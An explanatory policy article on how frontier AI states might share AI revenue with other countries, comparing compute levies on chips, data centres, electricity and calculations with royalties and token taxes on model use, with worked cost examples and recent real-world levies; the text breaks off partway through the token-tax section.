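# Sharing AI revenue between states: compute levies, royalties and dividend formulas

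## What interstate AI revenue sharing is and why a state might pay

Interstate AI revenue sharing is an arrangement in which frontier states, which host developers of the most advanced AI models, pay part of the money AI brings in to recipient states, which develop no such models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists the US and China as the main frontier states at the start of 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. No binding scheme of this kind appears to exist. The idea comes from policy papers, draft treaties and moral philosophy, and its mechanisms come from ordinary taxation.

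The idea of sharing AI revenue between states comes from a worry about where the industry is located. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adopts a distinction between a "Compute North", a handful of rich countries that hold the advanced chips and have legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" that has to rent computing power ("compute") from the North. Most of the leading model companies are also in the North. Northern governments can therefore decide how heavily to tax the industry, a power that Southern governments mostly lack.

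### How the money would move

A frontier state charges its AI companies and pays part of the proceeds into a common pool, which a formula divides among recipients. Suppose the companies earn $400 billion in revenue and the state charges them 5% of it, raising $20 billion. The state keeps $15 billion and pays $5 billion into an international pool. If the recipient states have 5 billion residents and the formula gives each resident an equal amount, each person's share is one dollar, and a country of 50 million people receives $50 million.

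The $400 billion is the tax base, the quantity on which a government calculates the charge, and 5% is the rate. Revenue is one possible base. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, and notes who pays each. Data-centre operators and cloud providers pay on electricity or floor space, chip importers and exporters pay on hardware, and employers pay on automation. All 34 are taxes for American local, state or federal governments, but an interstate scheme would have the same options.

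The party that pays a charge may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the question of who ends up poorer incidence, and in an international scheme it can undo part of the transfer. In the example above, suppose the companies recover half of the $20 billion by raising prices, and a fifth of their sales are to customers in recipient states. Those customers then pay $2 billion of the charge, while their countries receive $5 billion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns about tax burdens that fall on the wrong actors, who here would include the people the scheme is meant to help.

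One way to limit the damage is to tax economic rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a seller in business. A company that earns $100 from a service it would still supply for $70 has $30 of rent, and a tax on that $30 gives it no reason to stop. Frontier AI is a plausible source of rent. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point to very high training costs, which leave a few firms dominating the market, and to how software can spread almost instantly across available hardware. They also suspect that the industry is still charging low prices in order to grow. If so, a state that agrees to a share today gets a claim largely on future profits, which may not arrive.

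*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known related proposal, suggested that AI firms pledge in advance to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Under such a pledge the firm owes the money, whereas in an interstate scheme a state owes it, even if firms remit the tax.

### Three grounds for payment

The literature contains at least three reasons why a frontier state might commit to sharing AI revenue, and they differ on who should receive the money.

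A frontier state may pay other states to join an agreement under which they accept safety rules, enforce export controls or stay out of a race to build dangerous systems. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government could offer abroad, lists money alongside monitored access to models, security guarantees and seats on decision-making bodies. Washington could fix the payment in dollars or tie it to the profits of an index of AI-driven companies. The essay's precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which American aid rebuilt Western Europe and also gained the US allies and markets.

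If the payment is a price, the state that wants the deal pays a state whose refusal would hurt, so a state with nothing to withhold gets no payment. The sum has to exceed what the recipient gives up by signing. According to Dennis and colleagues, a recipient that believes the promise may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking a share of the benefits than by entering a risky race.

Cash may also not be enough to persuade the states that matter most. According to the essay, a country asked to give up something as large as its advanced AI programme might want "power-sharing", such as a say in how the leading models are used, because money alone would leave it exposed if the US later broke its word. A state could also spend the payment on chips and enter the race it was paid to stay out of, unless the agreement also limits what it may build.

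**A claim to a share.** On this view, the money morally belongs to more people than now hold it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing directly to them. Their five arguments appeal to human rights, beneficence, the luck of where one is born, the injustice of global economic institutions, and the "global tree of knowledge", the collective practice of creating knowledge on which any invention depends. *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a campaign with more than a thousand signatories, makes the last argument more bluntly, saying that everyone should get a dividend because AI companies trained their models on everyone's words and images and built on publicly funded research.

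Whoever holds the gains then pays, and the natural formula is an equal amount per person. People in frontier states are part of "everyone", so a scheme that pays only the other states is narrower than the principle behind it. Nor does "everyone contributed data" imply that everyone contributed equally. If payments followed the quantity of text and images each country had put online, rich countries with a long history on the internet would probably take most of the pool. Campaigners for an equal dividend therefore have a stronger case if they argue from common inheritance rather than from data.

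Under the human rights argument, need determines who should receive a share, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the argument is weaker once people's basic needs are met. They also think that giving people technology often has advantages over giving money, since development aid comes with conditions and distortions. Someone who accepts their whole case could therefore still prefer open models or free access over a cash transfer, but could not hold that the rest of the world has no claim at all.

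A country can also claim a share because it supplied something specific. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under which countries that provide genetic resources are supposed to share in the benefits of their use. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write that poorer countries usually don't get the resulting products, such as those developed for pandemics, in return for their genetic material. They add that the term "benefit-sharing" is itself contested, because "sharing" may mirror dependency and calling the profits "benefits" appears to deny that they come from extraction.

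**Compensation for losses.** AI may destroy jobs in countries that own none of it. Saadoun (2026) writes in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* that governments could need more revenue to support laid-off workers just as they lose the taxes those workers paid. Saadoun is writing about governments in general, but the shortfall is worse for a state that cannot tax the companies that gained from AI. Dennis and colleagues add that AI could erode the advantage many low- and middle-income countries have in labour-intensive work.

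Here the payer is the state whose companies profited from the displacement, and the recipient is any state, rich or poor, that lost wages and tax revenue. It is hard to prove how much of the loss AI caused. Suppose a call centre in one country closes after a client in a second country switches to a model from a third. A recession or a change in exchange rates might also have contributed, so somebody has to estimate how many of the jobs would have survived without AI. Unlike a claim to common inheritance, this claim would fade as workers found other jobs.

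An example shows how much these grounds differ. Three imaginary countries, each with 50 million people, are to share a pool of $3 billion. Country A has a middling income and enough engineers and data centres to consider a frontier AI programme. AI has cost it $3 billion in wages and taxes, and 1 million of its people live in extreme poverty. Country B is very poor, with 25 million people in extreme poverty, but has lost only $0.5 billion because it had few office jobs. Country C, which sells call-centre and back-office work abroad, has lost $6.5 billion and has 4 million people in extreme poverty.

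| How the pool is divided | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for not building frontier AI | $3.0bn | $0 | $0 |
| Equal claim per person | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
| Claim by number of people in extreme poverty | $0.1bn | $2.5bn | $0.4bn |
| Compensation in proportion to losses | $0.9bn | $0.15bn | $1.95bn |

Country B gets the most when shares are based on need and nothing when they are based on bargaining. The reverse is true of Country A, and some real countries are in its position. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing power and talent, although they would probably need to invest far more to keep up. Even an unbuilt project of this kind gives them some bargaining power.

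States that can't build AI can still have leverage as markets for it, so the zeros in the first row are too low for some of them. India could make demands because of its customers alone. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe it as the largest open market for the technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest market. Very poor states have little of either kind of leverage. If a government defends a scheme at home by pointing to the world's poor but negotiates the shares one state at a time, most of the money will probably go to states with more leverage.

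### How two frameworks classify money

Both of the main academic frameworks treat cash as one form of "benefit sharing" among several. Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production. A frontier state can share the inputs to AI (chips, data, skills), access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds. They list the motives for sharing separately: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the strategic interests of the frontier states. The distinction matters because a single transfer can serve one motive and fail another. For example, a country that spent its entire dividend on foreign AI subscriptions could become richer without becoming more independent.

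What recommends money, in their view, is its flexibility. A government can spend it on AI or on clinics, so it may value a dollar in cash above a dollar's worth of computing time. They consider both companies and public bodies as distributors, and for public bodies they describe three routes:

- A frontier state taxes AI profits and enlarges its foreign aid budget. This needs no new institution, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.
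- Governments and AI developers pay into a multilateral fund, which makes grants.
- A public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad, an international version of a proposal called the AI Growth Bond. Its income would rise with the value of the companies, and so, presumably, with the disruption they cause.

Of these, the multilateral fund is closest to the chain described above, provided that states are obliged to contribute. Dennis and colleagues concede that large-scale redistribution based on a single technology would be unusual. They leave open whether the formula should give states equal shares, allocate money by population, or give the least developed states larger or earlier payments.

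*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) gives redistribution a more prominent place, making it one of three pillars alongside technology transfer with capacity-building and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues treat safety as a possible motive for sharing and a constraint on it, while Adan and colleagues include it in the definition, as fair distribution "under conditions of safety". A payment made purely as compensation, with no safety commitment, would fit the GovAI scheme easily and the Oxford one less well.

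*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, offered India four practical ideas from an expert workshop ahead of the AI summit it was to host in February 2026: public AI infrastructure, a review of AI's effects after deployment, intellectual property arrangements, and coalitions based on shared needs. None of them transfers revenue. Because these were selected recommendations for one summit, the omission of redistribution is weak evidence of what the experts want and better evidence of what they thought governments might sign.

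### Would markets spread the gains anyway?

Deliberate sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through ordinary commerce, an objection Dennis and colleagues raise to their own subject. They had good evidence for it even at the start of 2025. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model, hundreds of millions of times in all, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world.

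The same study has figures that support the opposite conclusion. Moderate monthly use of a leading model through its programming interface (a million tokens, or fragments of text, in and a million out) cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet access. But prices per token were falling fast, so a case for permanent transfers based on the price of a subscription will not last long.

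The better reply is that cheap access and a share of the income are different things. Growiec and colleagues put the difference into a formula. In their model, the income that a country's residents receive from AI services is

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *ζ*) × *p* × *AI*

where *AI* is the quantity of AI services used in the country, *p* is their price, *τ* is the tax rate on them and *ζ* is the fraction of the AI that foreigners own. Take a country that spends $10 billion a year on AI, 95% of it foreign-owned, and leave tax aside. Its residents earn $0.5 billion from owning AI, and the other $9.5 billion goes abroad. They still get whatever the AI does for them, which may be worth far more than $10 billion. But they get it as users, and their own incomes have to come from somewhere else.

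How much that matters depends on wages. In the model, as long as AI remains a tool that people operate, its share of income shrinks towards zero and labour's share stays stable, so cheap access raises output and workers receive much of the gain. The redundancy objection is strong in that case. If AI can do every essential task without people, income goes to the owners of whatever scarce input AI still needs, which Growiec and colleagues expect to be physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. A country that owns little of this capital could then have excellent AI services but few residents who can afford them. Growiec and colleagues remark that inequality inside such a country would be the same whether foreigners or the AI systems themselves kept the gains.

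Competition complicates the reply because it lowers both the price of AI and the rent available for sharing. If markets did spread the gains, a charge on rent would automatically raise less, while a charge on chips or tokens would keep raising revenue, with customers paying more of it.

A recipient state might also tax AI on its own. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country such as Britain that buys its AI from foreign firms. As the share of computing located at home falls from 100% to 20%, a levy on the AI value recognised in the country still raises about 3.7% of national output, and a tax on the rent that leaves the country raises about 3.9%. Revenue holds steady in the model because neither tax depends on where the servers are. For a large, well-administered market, such taxes are a serious alternative to waiting for transfers from the United States or China. They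 would raise much less in a country whose people buy little AI, so the case for an interstate transfer is strongest there.

### How complete the proposals are

Existing proposals give little detail on how states would share AI revenue. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty whose article on sharing benefits commits the parties only to work in good faith towards "effective measures", with no base, rate or formula. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes technology transfer, modelled on World Trade Organization rules, to address the gap between rich and poor countries. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford summarises Francesco Fuso Nerini's argument that windfall taxes and social wealth funds tend to stop at national borders. The remedies suggested there include voluntary contributions from AI firms. The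 UN's proposed Global Fund for AI and the global dividend that Yelizarova advocates in *The Missing Institution* are both ways to distribute money, but they still need a dependable source of it.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, contains a much more detailed plan for an agreement between the US and China. According to a sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan includes national caps on the production of robots and computing hardware, tradable permits costing about $200,000 per robot, and a citizen's dividend of $45,000 in 2032. The reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-capita limit would cut into China's lead, and the US would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. The dispute would be about revenue as well as safety, because a larger cap is worth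 a lot of money at those permit prices.

The most complete recent design for payments between states comes from outside AI policy. Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* proposes a Global Justice Fund that would collect taxes on wealth and income worldwide, invest part of the proceeds in a sovereign fund and pay dividends to countries. The paper estimates that, in its main scenario, monetary incomes would rise for about 95–98% of people in the Global South and 85–95% in the Global North, but it still predicts fierce opposition from well beyond the ultra-rich. The design does not single out AI, so anyone adapting it would first have to choose which part of the industry to charge.

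## Levying compute: chips, data centres and electricity

Once a frontier state has agreed to share AI revenue, it has to decide what to tax. The physical equipment is the easiest part of the industry to find. Companies train and run models on specialised chips, which fill large data centres and use a lot of electricity. A compute levy is a charge on the chips, the data centres, the electricity or the calculations the chips perform. In *Taxing AI to serve public good* (2025), Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation thinks this is the most practical kind of AI tax and identifies energy, chips and compute time as the most tangible things to measure. A data centre is also harder to move abroad than profits, which a company can shift by rewriting a contract.

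### Where to collect

A government can collect a compute levy when a company sells a chip. The seller, exporter or importer remits a percentage of the invoice price, which customs officers already check. Few companies sell advanced AI chips, so a tax office would have few returns to audit. Smuggling can reduce revenue, as can transactions that are not sales. A company that designs chips for its own data centres may have no invoice to tax, and a foreign customer can avoid an export charge by renting time on chips that stay in the exporting country. Related companies can also sell to each other at artificially low prices.

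Once chips are installed, the government can charge the data-centre operator based on the hardware's value, much as it charges property tax. This covers chips that were never sold, which a levy on sales would miss. But the hardware is hard to assess because it loses most of its value within a few years, and operators will argue for the lowest valuation they can defend. They may also build just below any size threshold, or build their next site in another country.

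An electricity tax is simpler to run, because the utility can add it to the bill. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that utilities already meter consumption but that separating AI from other computing is much harder. For example, it is unclear whether the electricity behind a search engine's results is AI-related if those results later become training data. A government could instead tax all data-centre power, but then banks and video services would pay too. An operator with its own gas turbines has no utility bill, so the law would have to require a meter on site. The paper also raises the possibility of taxing reserved capacity. A company that books 100 megawatts and draws 60 would then pay tax on 100, which gives it a reason to forecast its needs accurately.

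Finally, a government can tax computation itself, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). No meter outside the building records these, so the tax office has to trust the operator's logs or estimate the total from the number of chips, their rated speed and their hours of use. Chips usually run below their rated speed, so the estimate would overcharge many operators. The same chip also performs more operations per second when it stores numbers in fewer bits, so the law would need a conversion rate between number formats. Operators can also under-report their computation, or train a model abroad and import only the trained model.

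In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht distinguishes taxing the stock of hardware from taxing its use. He regards a stock tax as a form of capital taxation and as the more common proposal. A chip's owner owes a stock tax even when the chip sits idle, but owes electricity and FLOP charges only when it runs.

### What the charges cost per hour

The charges are hard to compare because one is a percentage, another a price per megawatt-hour and another a price per calculation. They are easier to compare when converted to a charge per hour of use of one chip. A chip that costs $40,000, draws 1.4 kilowatts and runs 80% of the time for four years is used for about 28,000 hours, so the hardware costs $1.43 an hour. A 5% levy on the purchase adds $2,000, or about 7 cents an hour. An electricity tax of $10 per megawatt-hour is one cent per kilowatt-hour, so it adds 1.4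 cents an hour, or slightly more with the chip's share of the cooling.

For the FLOP charge, suppose the chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At 2 cents per 10¹⁸ calculations, the operator pays 7.2 cents an hour.

| Point of collection | Who remits | What the tax office measures | Example rate | Cost per working hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale or export | Seller, exporter or importer | Invoice price | 5%, once | 7.1 cents |
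| Installed hardware | Data-centre operator | Assessed value | 2% of original price, every year | 11.4 cents |
| Electricity | Utility, or operator with its own generators | Megawatt-hours | $10 per megawatt-hour | 1.4 cents |
| Calculations | Data-centre operator | Reported FLOP | 2 cents per 10¹⁸ | 7.2 cents |

The headline rates are a poor guide to the cost. Over four years, a 2% annual levy costs more than a 5% levy on the sale if the hardware's assessed value stays fixed. If that value instead falls by a quarter of the original price each year, both levies cost $2,000. The electricity tax would have to rise to about $51 per megawatt-hour to cost the same.

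Idle time also raises the cost of a hardware levy per working hour. If the chip works only 40% of the time, the 5% levy doubles to 14 cents per working hour, while the electricity and FLOP charges per working hour stay the same. Hardware levies therefore probably favour large operators that can keep their chips busy.

### Why a fixed charge per calculation drifts

A treaty might fix a charge per FLOP for years. During that time, chips will get cheaper per calculation, and models will need fewer calculations for the same job. These two improvements affect the levy differently. Suppose a job needs 10¹⁸ calculations. With the chip above, the hardware for it costs about 40 cents and the levy is 2 cents.

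| What changes | Hardware cost of the job | Levy on the job | Levy as a share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 cents | 2 cents | 5% |
| Each calculation costs a quarter as much | 10 cents | 2 cents | 20% |
| The model needs a quarter of the calculations | 10 cents | 0.5 cents | 5% |
| Both | 2.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 20% |

Better chips raise the levy as a share of hardware cost, because the levy stays at 2 cents while the hardware cost falls. After a second fourfold improvement in chips alone, the levy would be 80% of the hardware cost. A fourfold improvement in models leaves the percentage unchanged but cuts the levy revenue from each job, so total revenue is maintained only if customers run four times as many jobs. If customers keep paying the old price because the job is worth it to them, the developer's margin grows while the levy shrinks, so a charge per FLOP fails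 to capture the rent that a sharing scheme is most meant to share.

An electricity tax has a similar weakness, because the tax per calculation falls as chips become more energy-efficient. A levy set as a percentage of the hardware price does not need adjusting as chips improve. Negotiators could tie the FLOP charge to the going rental price of a chip, but a percentage levy would achieve the same result more simply.

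### The levies governments have adopted

The nearest thing to an international chip levy is the US government's cut of AI chip sales to China. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15% of the proceeds (Fortune, 2025). Officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were soon presenting the arrangement as a model for other sellers of sensitive technology, according to another Fortune article (2025).

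In a filing that month, quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia described the 15% fee as an "expectation" of US officials, with no published regulation behind it. The company had not yet shipped any H20 chips under the new licences. O'Neil wrote in November that the US "already imposes" the fee and that it showed how a tax on AI inputs could work, which went further than Nvidia's statements support.

In January 2026 the government switched to a tariff. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation published in the Federal Register, put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips from 15 January, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*). Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer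 products, civil industry and public bodies are exempt. The duty therefore applies to chips that are not for use in the United States, as the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200. The chips enter the United States, where the importer pays the duty, and then go on to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules that out. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the United States charges the duty on import. Any scheme that relied on an American export fee would face the same obstacle.

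On the $40,000 chip in the example, a 25% duty would cost about 36 cents per working hour, five times as much as the 5% levy. So far, though, there has been little trade to tax. The first H200s to reach China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Sales of licensed chips in this family then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. If customs valued those chips at their sale price, the duty would be $600 million.

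By mid-November Nvidia had stopped the shipments to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland. A levy on trade between two rival frontier states would be an unreliable source of funds for a dividend, because either government can end the trade.

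Western Standard reports that Alberta, in Canada, will apply a 2% levy on installed computer hardware from 31 December 2026 to data centres that connect to the grid and have a capacity of at least 75 megawatts. A 75-megawatt site that used three-quarters of its power for chips like the one in the example would hold about 40,000 of them, worth $1.6 billion when new. It would owe about $32 million a year, assuming an annual levy on the original price. To ease the burden, the province is considering deferrals during construction and early operation, and fixed annual payments in place of the fluctuating levy.

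Operators can set the whole levy against their provincial corporate income tax. An operator that owes $32 million in levy and $20 million in income tax pays $32 million in all. If its income tax rises to $50 million, it pays $50 million and the levy adds nothing. The levy is effectively a minimum tax, which mainly affects operators that report little profit in Alberta. A promise to share "the proceeds of the levy" could therefore mislead a recipient state, because the government might collect $32 million in levy from the operator and lose nearly as much in income tax. An agreement would have to say whether the shared amount is gross or net of the lost income tax.

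Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax directly on data-centre power use, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. At an illustrative rate of $10 per megawatt-hour, a data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million. Ohio's regulator has instead used utility rates, requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects households from the cost of power lines built for demand that never materialises, but it isn't a tax and creates no fund to share.

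Other governments may follow. In October 2026 the Australian senator David Pocock called for a 5% levy on AI data centres. The levy would raise $500 million, according to The Point, which implies a base of about $10 billion a year. Pocock compared the revenue with Australia's annual spending on new social and affordable housing through a national fund. Alberta's technology minister also defended the 2% levy in domestic terms, as a fair deal for Albertans, and the US proclamation does not provide for payments to other countries. If a Chinese buyer pays more for a chip because of the American duty, money crosses a border, but it goes to the treasury of a frontier state.

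### Taxing inputs or taxing consumption

Many economists think compute is the wrong thing to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that governments should for now tax the AI services people buy for themselves and leave alone the equipment that businesses use to produce things. They compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

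A compute levy can waste resources by changing how companies do their work. Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of computing or with $103 of staff time and older software. A 5% compute levy raises the first option to $105, so the company picks the second. The job now uses $3 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government instead puts the 5% on the finished product, the tax is the same however the company does the work, so the company chooses computing and the government collects revenue. This is also why Korinek and Lockwood would exempt sales between businesses from a token tax, a charge on the text or other data that a model processes. Otherwise the tax would become part of a product's cost and be taxed again when the product was sold.

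In PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, Yale economist Pascual Restrepo similarly objects that a compute tax would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection along with everything else, and that a heavy one could push American AI development overseas. Relocation is a less serious problem if all the main frontier states charge similar rates, though getting them to do so is a separate problem. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford would rather correct the existing tax system, under which a company that replaces workers with machines pays less tax in total than one that keeps them. That might repair a frontier state's own budget but would give other countries no share of the revenue.

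The best reply to the waste argument is that AI companies may earn large rents that profit taxes fail to reach. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government should not tax inputs to production, but their proof assumes, among other conditions, that there are no pure profits or that the government can tax them away. If AI companies do earn such rents, the proof does not rule out a levy on compute.

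A compute levy might not come out of those rents, because even a seller with a huge margin may pass it on to buyers. Suppose a dominant seller makes a chip for $10,000 and charges $40,000, and the government takes 5% of the sale price. If every extra $1,000 on the price loses the seller the same number of customers, the seller profits most by raising the price by only about $260 and absorbing the rest of the levy. But if every extra 1% loses the same percentage of customers, the seller profits most by charging about $42,100, and buyers pay the whole levy. Korinek and Lockwood also want to tax rents, but through a corporate tax with deductions that spare ordinary returns on investment.

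The other reply is O'Neil's, that a compute levy is easy to collect. A tax that would be wasteful in theory may still be better than one a government can't enforce. Korinek and Lockwood accept that administration limits what is possible, but they also think digital services are easy to monitor, so a consumer subscription may be no harder to tax than a chip. Ease of collection probably matters more between governments, because a foreign inspector could check a count of chips or a meter reading more easily than a multinational company's accounts.

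Taxing AI consumption is also awkward for revenue sharing, because governments usually collect consumption taxes where the consumer lives and exempt exports. A frontier state would tax its own residents' AI subscriptions but collect nothing on sales to Brazil or Kenya, whose governments could tax those sales themselves. This would suit countries with many paying users, but the rest would still depend on transfers.

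Korinek and Lockwood leave open the option of taxing AI's equipment later. They describe a possible stage in which AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly all the surplus in more data centres and power plants. Such companies would report little profit and sell little to human consumers, so the taxes recommended for today would collect little from them. Governments might then have to tax the build-up of resources directly.

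According to The National (2024), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised against a specific tax on AI investment in a 2024 study, fearing it would harm productivity, and preferred stronger taxes on capital income in general. In October 2026, a panel at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok considered where to tax the largest technology companies, how to balance taxes on labour and capital, and whether governments should put special charges on compute, energy or AI subscriptions. A tax that slows the replacement of workers may protect jobs but also delays gains in productivity and wages, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026).

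Adrian Brown, who runs the Windfall Trust, told the panel about a model of the rich countries in the OECD. Under the assumption that AI displaces about 30% of workers over ten years, government revenue would fall by 3–4%, or by as much as 8% if income and profits that move abroad are included. In the worst case, money leaving the country therefore accounts for about half of the loss or slightly more, and an interstate transfer could address that part. Brown also pointed out that AI could make some services very cheap or free. This is a problem for Korinek and Lockwood's approach because a percentage tax on a free service raises nothing, while the chips and electricity used to provide it still have a price.

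The debate does not seem to have changed the IMF's position. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reported in November that the IMF was not proposing an AI tax but wanted tax systems to adapt because AI may shrink taxable income.

### Who pays a fee on chip exports

An export fee is politically attractive to a frontier state because the customers who might have to pay it are foreigners who can't vote there. Because those customers are foreign, the fee can also take money from the countries that a sharing scheme is meant to help.

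Suppose a chipmaker has more orders than chips and can sell each one at home for $40,000 without paying a fee. If exports carry a 5% fee, a foreign buyer who offers $40,000 leaves the chipmaker with only $38,000. The chipmaker will sell at home unless the foreign buyer raises the offer to about $42,100 and so bears the entire fee. If a levy applied to all sales instead, the seller would bear most of it during a shortage, because the seller couldn't escape it by choosing another customer and buyers were already paying as much as they were willing to.

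Foreign buyers have more bargaining power when they can do without the chip. China is developing its own chips, so Nvidia might have to absorb part of a charge on sales there. A small country with no chip industry and few alternative suppliers has less choice. A fee that applies only to sales to China costs recipient states nothing directly, because China is a frontier state, but extending the fee to all buyers could make recipient states pay it too.

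A simple formula shows when recipient states gain as a group. Let *R* be the revenue, *s* the fraction of it that the frontier state passes on to them, *m* their share of the taxed purchases, and *b* the fraction of the charge that buyers bear. Their net gain is

(*s* − *m* × *b*) × *R*

Suppose recipient states buy $20 billion of chips a year, buyers bear the whole charge, and the frontier state gives recipient states a quarter of the revenue. A 5% fee on those exports raises $1 billion. The recipients pay all of it and get back $250 million, so they lose $750 million. If the frontier state instead charges 5% on all $200 billion of its companies' chip sales, at home and abroad, it raises $10 billion. The recipients still pay $1 billion but get back $2.5 billion, a gain of $1.5 billion. The true gain would be smaller, because data centres in the frontier state would pass on some of the levy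 in the price of AI services, which recipient states also buy.

The gains and losses would also differ within the group. A country building data centres would pay the fee on every chip it imports, while a country that imports none would still collect its dividend. If the dividend is an equal amount per person, the countries building data centres would subsidise the others.

A chip levy could also make it more expensive for countries to build their own computing power. The American duty exempts chips for use in US data centres. If Washington extended the duty to chips bound for every other country and kept the exemption, a Kenyan company that bought chips for a site in Nairobi would pay 25%, while one that rented the same chips in Virginia would not. The fee would then push the states it is meant to benefit towards renting. Exempting poorer importers would help, although Chinese or European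 buyers could try to route orders through an exempt country. A levy at the same rate on hardware the frontier state installs at home would remove the advantage of renting without creating that loophole.

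## Charging royalties on the use of frontier models

A compute levy charges for equipment, but a government can instead take a share of what customers pay to use AI models, such as the price of a chatbot subscription or of the tokens a company's software uses. The country where the user lives could tax the purchase and keep the money, or the frontier state could owe a royalty on its developers' worldwide sales and pay it into a common pool.

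### Where the money from a $100 purchase goes

Suppose a customer buys $100 of model use from an American developer, and the rate is 5% in both designs. Kenya has about 1% of the recipient states' population, and the pool pays the same amount per person.

| Who buys | The user's country taxes the purchase | The frontier state owes a royalty |
|---|---|---|
| A customer in Kenya | Kenya keeps $5 | The US pays $5 into the pool, and Kenya gets 5 cents |
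| A customer in Germany | Germany keeps $5, and Kenya gets nothing | The US pays $5 into the pool, and Kenya gets 5 cents |
| A customer in the US | The US keeps $5, and Kenya gets nothing | The US pays $5 into the pool, and Kenya gets 5 cents |

Under the royalty, Kenya would get less from its own residents' AI purchases than under a national tax at the same rate, but it would also get a share of the revenue from purchases elsewhere. It gains overall if its share of the recipients' population is larger than its share of the world's spending on AI. With $400 billion of worldwide sales, the royalty would raise $20 billion and Kenya would receive $200 million. A 5% Kenyan tax would raise as much only if Kenyans spent $4 billion a year on AI. Singapore, with about 6 million people, would receive only about $24 million, so its own 5% tax would raise more once its residents spent over $480 million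 a year.

A country could tax purchases and also collect a dividend, though a $100 purchase would then carry both the tax and the royalty. The developer may raise its price to cover either charge. If a Kenyan customer ends up paying a Kenyan tax, the money at least stays in Kenya, whereas $5 paid as a royalty leaves the country and 5 cents comes back as a dividend.

### How a token tax works

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for taxing model use in the user's country. The tax would be a percentage of what the developer bills for tokens. At 10%, a developer that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. Because the tax depends on the customer's location, the developer can't avoid it by running the model in a low-tax country, and states without AI companies get revenue.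 Companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt.

The tax would cover only final consumption, for the reason Korinek and Lockwood give for exempting business inputs. A household would pay it on a subscription, but a company that bought a chatbot from another company would not. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, and the exemption leaves a gap in it. An airline that replaces its call-centre staff with a model buys the model as an input and sells flights, so nobody pays a token tax on the model's work.

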